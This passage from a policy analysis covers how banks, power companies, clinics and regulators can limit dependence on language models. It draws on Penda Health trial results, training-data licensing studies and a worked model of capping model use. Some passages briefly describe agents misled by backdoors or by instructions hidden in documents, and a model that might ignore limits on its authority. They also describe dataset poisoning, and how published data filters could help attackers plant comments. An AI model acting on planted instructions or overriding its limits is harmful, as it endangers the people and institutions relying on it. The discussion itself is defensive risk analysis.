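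### Four ways to limit the damage

A bank can reduce its dependence by adding a second supplier, running a model on its own machines, keeping a manual process or restricting what an agent may do, each of which deals with a different failure.

| Measure | Protects against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | An outage, withdrawal or price rise at one supplier | A failure at a cloud both use, and errors both models make |
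| Model run in-house | Withdrawal or unwanted changes by the developer | The bank's own hardware failures, and flaws already in the model |
| Manual fallback | The loss of any model | Work beyond what staff can handle, and skills they have lost |
| Limits on agents | Harmful or excessive actions | Loss of the service, and bad advice that a person follows |

How much a second supplier helps depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose each is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a shared cloud causes half of each supplier's downtime, they will be down together for at least 4.4 hours a year. Form3, a British payments company, says it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, 2026).

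A bank must test the second model on its own cases before it needs to switch. It could also send that model a small share of everyday work so staff notice when its answers change. But the Financial Stability Board warns that too many suppliers make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

If a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot switch it off or change it, so earlier test results still apply. Small language models make this more practical because they need much less computing power. Some Japanese firms told their regulator that they used open-source options to avoid relying on particular suppliers. But the bank's copy keeps any backdoor it came with, and the bank has to maintain the machines and fix security problems itself.

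Staff can take over from any model, but only up to their capacity. Suppose a bank's model processes 2,000 loan applications a day and a person needs five minutes for each. Replacing the model would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. If the bank has kept five trained people, they can process 480 applications a day, and after three days 4,560 will be waiting. The bank's fallback plan therefore needs an order of priority for applications. A timed exercise would show whether five minutes each is realistic.

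Limits on an agent's authority protect against a model that keeps running but does the wrong thing, perhaps because of a backdoor or an instruction hidden in a document. A bank might let an agent prepare payments but require a person to release them, or let it pay only approved recipients. If the bank limits the size of each payment, it also needs to limit the total, because an agent restricted to £1,000 at a time could still send £5 million in 5,000 payments. The software that enforces these limits should be separate from the model, which might otherwise ignore them.

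A shut-off control is the last resort if those limits fail. Using it creates an outage, so the bank needs a manual process ready and a record of which payments the agent had already sent. Otherwise staff could pay some people twice and others not at all.

### Power stations and other infrastructure

Power companies have more reason than banks to keep language models from controlling their systems directly. A bank can usually leave a loan application until the next day, but a power grid has to match supply with demand every second, so staff would have no time to look up an exit plan if a model controlling the grid failed.

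The use of AI in the power grid is growing. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists uses such as predictive maintenance, spotting unusual events and managing energy use. Citing a 2024 Department of Energy report, it says that generative AI extends these uses to planning the grid, issuing permits and supporting operations. The department's researchers warned that such models can give varying answers unless operators take precautions. Such variation is dangerous when software is opening and closing switches, though tolerable when an engineer is comparing several plans for a new power line.

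In December 2025 the American agency CISA issued guidance with Australian and other partners on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical machinery. It strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also advises operators to keep people responsible, plan for AI failures, and prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that let an outside AI system in. With such a design, a language model could alert an engineer to unusual vibration in a pump but could not stop the pump, though the engineer could still act on a false alert.

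This guidance is advisory and mainly concerns how an individual operator uses AI. If energy regulators adopted DORA's method of combining registers, they could discover, for example, that twenty power companies rely on the same model for maintenance, even though each had followed the guidance. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water as high-risk. Such systems will have to meet the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight once those rules apply, but the rules don't include a count of shared suppliers.

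The American military has put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by ARI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department has also given Palantir's Maven Smart System a permanent place in its budget and plans to use it across military command. A long-term commitment can make a system more reliable, but it also makes the supplier harder to replace.

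### The proposal to make AI a critical sector

ARI wants the president to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, like energy and finance. The sector would include model developers, data centres built for AI, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The government would choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong, set up channels for sharing threat information and develop security standards. ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements.

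CISA's framework for recognising a new sector has four tests. The sector must have assets with a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must manage its risks poorly, and coordination must bring real benefits. ARI has a good argument on the last two. For example, if a developer found that attackers had poisoned a widely used dataset, no single company would know every hospital and utility whose model had trained on it. An agency with a map of the sector could help warn them.

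The case is less clear on the other two. Data centres and chips already fall partly within the information technology sector, so a new designation could leave two agencies responsible for the same data centre. On disruption, the available evidence suggests that many organizations still use language models for work that people could do by hand, though more slowly. That may change quickly, and a government might reasonably want a lead agency in place before it does.

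ARI's plan mainly protects AI suppliers from attack and helps them warn their customers. Financial supervision also covers what customers will do if a supplier fails. A designation that left this out would not require a power company to have another supplier, a manual process or any other way to operate without the model.

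## What the rules cost and who pays

A rule on training data can make a model worse by removing useful text, and a rule against using models can let through mistakes that a model would have caught. Researchers have measured a few of these harms. Some affect developers, but others affect authors, small firms and patients who have no part in making the rules.

### Training only on openly licensed text

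The strictest data rule would let developers train only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for any use. To see what a model would lose, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books, for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They left out text whose licence forbids commercial use. They also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

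Checking the licences took a lot of manual work. A web page may display an open licence that covers only one photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand. They also hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels and rejected several datasets whose labels they did not trust. After filtering, about 1.8 terabytes of text remained, roughly 460 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 33 times as much text, much of it synthetic.

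The team then trained two models called Comma with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both runs had to repeat much of the text. The table compares them with models trained on unlicensed text. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks with ten attempts each. In HellaSwag, the model has to continue everyday scenes sensibly. The average covers eleven tests.

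| Model | Training tokens, trillions | MMLU | HumanEval | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 76.2 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma | 1 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 76.2 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 74.1 | 58.8 |
| Comma | 2 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 71.3 |

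Training only on openly licensed text does little harm to a model's average score when size and amount of training are held equal. Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile, did well on exam questions and code but badly on questions about everyday scenes, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and hobby sites. Its narrow lead among models trained on 1 trillion tokens may be partly due to technique, because the team averaged ten checkpoints to make the final model. Without this step, its average score falls to 53.6, below three of its five rivals.

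Comma compares much less favourably with Qwen3. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair test of the data, because Qwen3 trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But a developer limited to openly licensed text could not easily match that. The longer Comma run already went through some sources 16 times, and heavy repetition tends to bring diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B is also a small model from 2025, so a hospital that accepted only models like Comma would be much further behind the best models of late 2026. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

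A licensing rule can also lower the quality of the data. Books published in the United States before 1929 are out of copyright, and a medical textbook from that period would recommend treatments that doctors have long abandoned. Books this old made up only about 1 per cent of Comma's main training mix, but a developer that needed more text might use more of them.

Requiring developers to publish their data is a different and probably much cheaper rule. The K2 Team published the data for a model with 379 billion weights, so developers can do this for large models too.

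### When websites opt out

A milder rule lets developers use any web page unless its owner objects. Owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. The Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind the licence audits, studied the spread of these objections in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and reports that restrictions have spread rapidly since mid-2023. By April 2024, respecting them would have removed 5 to 7 per cent of the tokens in three large web collections.

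For January 2025, Fan and colleagues put the loss at 8 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This is a different collection, so the figures cannot be used to tell how fast opt-outs were growing. The sites that contributed most to the loss were mainly news, science and health publishers. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, an archive that respects an opt-out only when it collects a page. If a site opts out later, it stays in the older copies unless the developer checks again.

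Fan and colleagues measured the effect on performance by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without the opted-out sites. The model trained without those sites averaged 42.8 per cent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the other averaged 42.5. Removing another 1,158 news sites barely changed the result, partly because other websites republish news. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent.

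Medicine was different. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed it, and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent. Adding news or mathematics pages instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points, so the medical gain is probably real, though small. The gain did not appear consistently in a model with much less training.

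These models were too weak to settle the question for commercial models. Both of those trained from scratch scored 32.0 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so the test could easily have missed a difference in knowledge between them. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the gap grows with model size, but they still recommend that developers respect opt-outs. Three of them also lead the Swiss Apertus project. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents the project's first models as "open and compliant".

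Respecting opt-outs seems to do little harm to a general assistant so far. A hospital has more reason to worry, because health sites are among the most likely to opt out. Openly licensed research could replace some of the missing medical text, since medicine is the largest field among the papers in the Common Pile, with about 2.4 million papers. A developer could also pay for the missing text.

### What disclosure costs a developer

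Naming a source can expose a developer to a lawsuit. Kandpal and colleagues note that rights holders have brought many cases against developers, with possible damages in the billions of dollars, and have used copyright law to force the removal of public datasets such as the Pile. The *New York Times*, for example, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Whether training on copyrighted text is legal remains disputed, so even a developer that wins may face years of legal costs.

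That is a strong commercial reason for developers to keep their sources secret, but it does little to show that secrecy serves the public. If the use was unlawful, secrecy leaves authors with a loss they can't identify well enough to claim for. If it was lawful, a government could protect developers by clarifying the law, without hiding the sources from everyone else.

Developers have a better argument for keeping their data proportions and filters secret. The Common Pile team found that the size of a source says little about its quality, so they trained a separate model on each large source to help decide how often to repeat it. Rivals can now copy the resulting proportions for free. xAI's claim that its datasets are trade secrets would be easier to accept for proportions and filters than for a list of its main sources, since many competitors probably use the same ones.

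Disclosure may also help attackers. Graf and colleagues used one developer's published filters to estimate how often planted comments would reach the training data, and an attacker could use the same filters to refine comments before posting them. Naming Common Crawl as a source reveals much less, since an attacker would already guess that developers use it.

Researchers need the text itself to study what a model memorises or to check for leaked test questions. Rights holders need to know which works the developer used. A hospital may need only a few facts, such as whether its exam questions were in the data and how old the dosing advice was. A sensible rule would therefore make the main sources and dates public and let only inspectors see the detailed filters and proportions. Independent researchers would be worse off than under full publication, but much better off than they are with most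 commercial models.

### Whether the rules favour large firms

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A rule that required this would leave the market to a few companies and to developers who could manage with text that is free to use. Opt-outs may have a similar effect if publishers block every crawler and then sell access to whoever pays most. The medical results suggest that a start-up making a clinical model would be affected sooner than one making a general chatbot. It is still unclear how much licensing has reduced competition.

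Much of the cost of paperwork is the same for every firm, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a disclosure takes £100,000 of staff time to prepare, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of £1 million and 0.01 per cent for a firm with revenue of £1 billion. Small banks are at the same disadvantage when they must test the models they rent.

However, the first European summaries suggest that small developers can manage disclosure. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries from smaller organizations and none from the largest. A developer that keeps good records and uses few sources has less to disclose and faces less risk in disclosing it. Larger companies can more easily afford staff to prepare the summaries, but they may have more to lose in court.

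Shared datasets can also reduce the advantage of large firms. A small firm can use the Common Pile without repeating the licence checks. The Mozilla Foundation, a venture capital firm and public research bodies helped pay for the work. Governments that want strict licensing without driving out small developers could fund more of these collections, though taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

### Whether confidential audits would satisfy both sides

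Suppose a hospital sends an auditor 500 medical exam questions. The auditor searches the developer's training data on a secure computer and tells the hospital that 60 of them appear there. The hospital can then discount the model's exam score, and no rival or attacker learns how the developer filters its data. Buyers could find such an audit more useful than a public summary because it answers their specific question.

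Audits would satisfy rights holders only if auditors shared their findings with them too. A publisher might submit a list of its textbooks and ask which ones the developer used. But a positive answer would be evidence for a lawsuit, so developers that fear litigation would resist this as strongly as public disclosure. If the auditor kept the answer secret, the publisher would be no better off. A confidential audit can therefore settle the conflict over trade secrets and security, but a court or legislature would have to settle the one over copyright.

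The auditor would also need proof that the developer had trained on the data it showed, and producing that proof adds computing costs. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds problems may lose the next contract. A regulator could instead appoint the auditors and charge developers according to their revenue, so small firms would pay less.

### A second check in Kenyan clinics

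Limits on use also allow harm that a model would have prevented, and this harm is less visible. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients there and often have no senior doctor to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o as the officer completes each part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer may ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

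*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the officers at each clinic to receive AI Consult, so 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. The table gives the results for the seven-week main study period.

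| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, per cent | 95 per cent confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 31.8 | 21.9 to 40.5 | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3 | 1.0 to 18.8 | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0 | 6.9 to 24.2 | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7 | 6.8 to 18.3 | 13.9 |

At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, this would mean about 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors and 29,000 fewer treatment errors. The officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those who did not. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, although some officers may only have learned to write notes that did not trigger a red response.

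OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel of doctors and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees were co-authors. The panel did not know which group each visit belonged to, which reduces the risk of bias. But it saw only the written record, and AI Consult encouraged officers to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

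The benefit also depended on management. In the first month, while Penda was still speeding up the software, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Visits were longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, so a busy clinic might have to see fewer patients or hire more staff.

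### Whether the patients recovered better

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the other patients said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a second trial, which mainly examined patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Three authors worked for Penda, and none listed OpenAI as an employer.

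Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). These raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the clinics contributed very uneven numbers of patients to the two groups. At one, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a cut of 45 per cent to a rise of 8 per cent. The trial did not show that the tool helped patients recover, though it could have missed a modest benefit. Epocrates, a medical reference service, says that detecting one in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

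Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had alerted her to a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case cannot show that the tool works, but the benefit of treating a child like this may take months to appear.

The trial did confirm that the notes improved. Experts were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in the AI group. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but they judged 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Unlike in the earlier study, the median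 visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

Using the model cost about four US cents per patient, or roughly $16,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. This excludes the cost of building the tool and coaching staff. Even a small benefit to patients could justify that price, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Patients with no other second opinion would lose the most from a general ban on models in clinical decisions. A rule that left the final decision to a clinician would still allow AI Consult.

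Neither study tested what would happen if GPT-4o developed a fault that affected every Penda clinic at once. Researchers mostly cannot measure this risk, because such a rare failure is unlikely to appear in a trial lasting a few months, but a regulator still has to weigh it against the measurable benefit.

### When a cap on use is worth its cost

One possible compromise is to cap the share of cases that a model may handle. An invented example shows when this would help. Suppose all errors are equally serious, and a model used in every case would prevent 10,000 of them a year. Each year there is also a 2 per cent chance of a shared fault that causes 500,000 errors, so the fault would cause an average of 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 errors a year.

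Let x be the share of cases that the model handles. If both the benefit and the expected cost are proportional to x, the net gain is

10,000x − 10,000x = 0

at every level of use. A cap of one half would give up 5,000 prevented errors to avoid an expected 5,000 others. But if the fault's cost grows with the square of the share, the net gain is

10,000x − 10,000x².

| Share of cases | Errors prevented | Net gain if cost is proportional | Expected cost if it grows with the square | Net gain if cost grows with the square |
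|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 2,500 | 0 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 75 per cent | 7,500 | 0 | 5,625 | 1,875 |
| 100 per cent | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The best level of use is now one half, which avoids a net 2,500 errors a year. To justify a cap because of shared faults, a regulator therefore needs evidence that the harm grows faster than use. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to use, full use is better when the benefit is larger and no use is better when the harm is larger.

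A cap may not be justified even if the expected cost grows faster than the benefit. If the expected cost at full use were 5,000 instead of 10,000, the net gain would be 10,000x − 5,000x², where x is the share of cases the model handles. That gain keeps rising until the model handles every case. In general, for a benefit B and an expected cost C at full use, the share that gives the largest net gain is B ÷ (2C), or full use if that is more than 1.

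Harm could plausibly grow faster than the use of a model. In an outage, hospitals with working systems can take patients from those without, but not if every hospital's system fails at once. If a model recommends wrong doses, doctors may take longer to notice when few other hospitals work without the model and get better results. If wider use doubles both the number of patients affected each day and the number of days before anyone notices, the total harm is four times as large. Regulators could look for this pattern in past outages and drug recalls, though such events may be poor guides to language models.

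A cap could also make sense if the benefit shrinks as use expands. At Penda, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5 per cent in visits where it raised a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16.0 per cent overall. A hospital that started with the cases where a model helps most would gain less each time it extended the model to more cases. This is a reason to choose the cases carefully, but a fixed percentage would be a crude way to choose them.

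Limiting each model's share of cases may be better than limiting the total use of models. Suppose two equally good models each handle half the cases and never fail for the same reason. Together they still prevent 10,000 errors. If the harm from each fault grows with the square of that model's share, each model's expected harm is equivalent to 2,500 errors. The net gain is then 5,000, twice as much as with the cap on total use. Real models share some errors, which would reduce this advantage, and if the two models always failed together, the net gain would return to zero.

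The people harmed by a cap are also hard to identify. In the example, a cap of one half allows 5,000 preventable errors a year, and few of the patients would know that a model might have helped them. In return, the cap would reduce the errors from a shared fault, which occurs on average once in 50 years, from 500,000 to 125,000.
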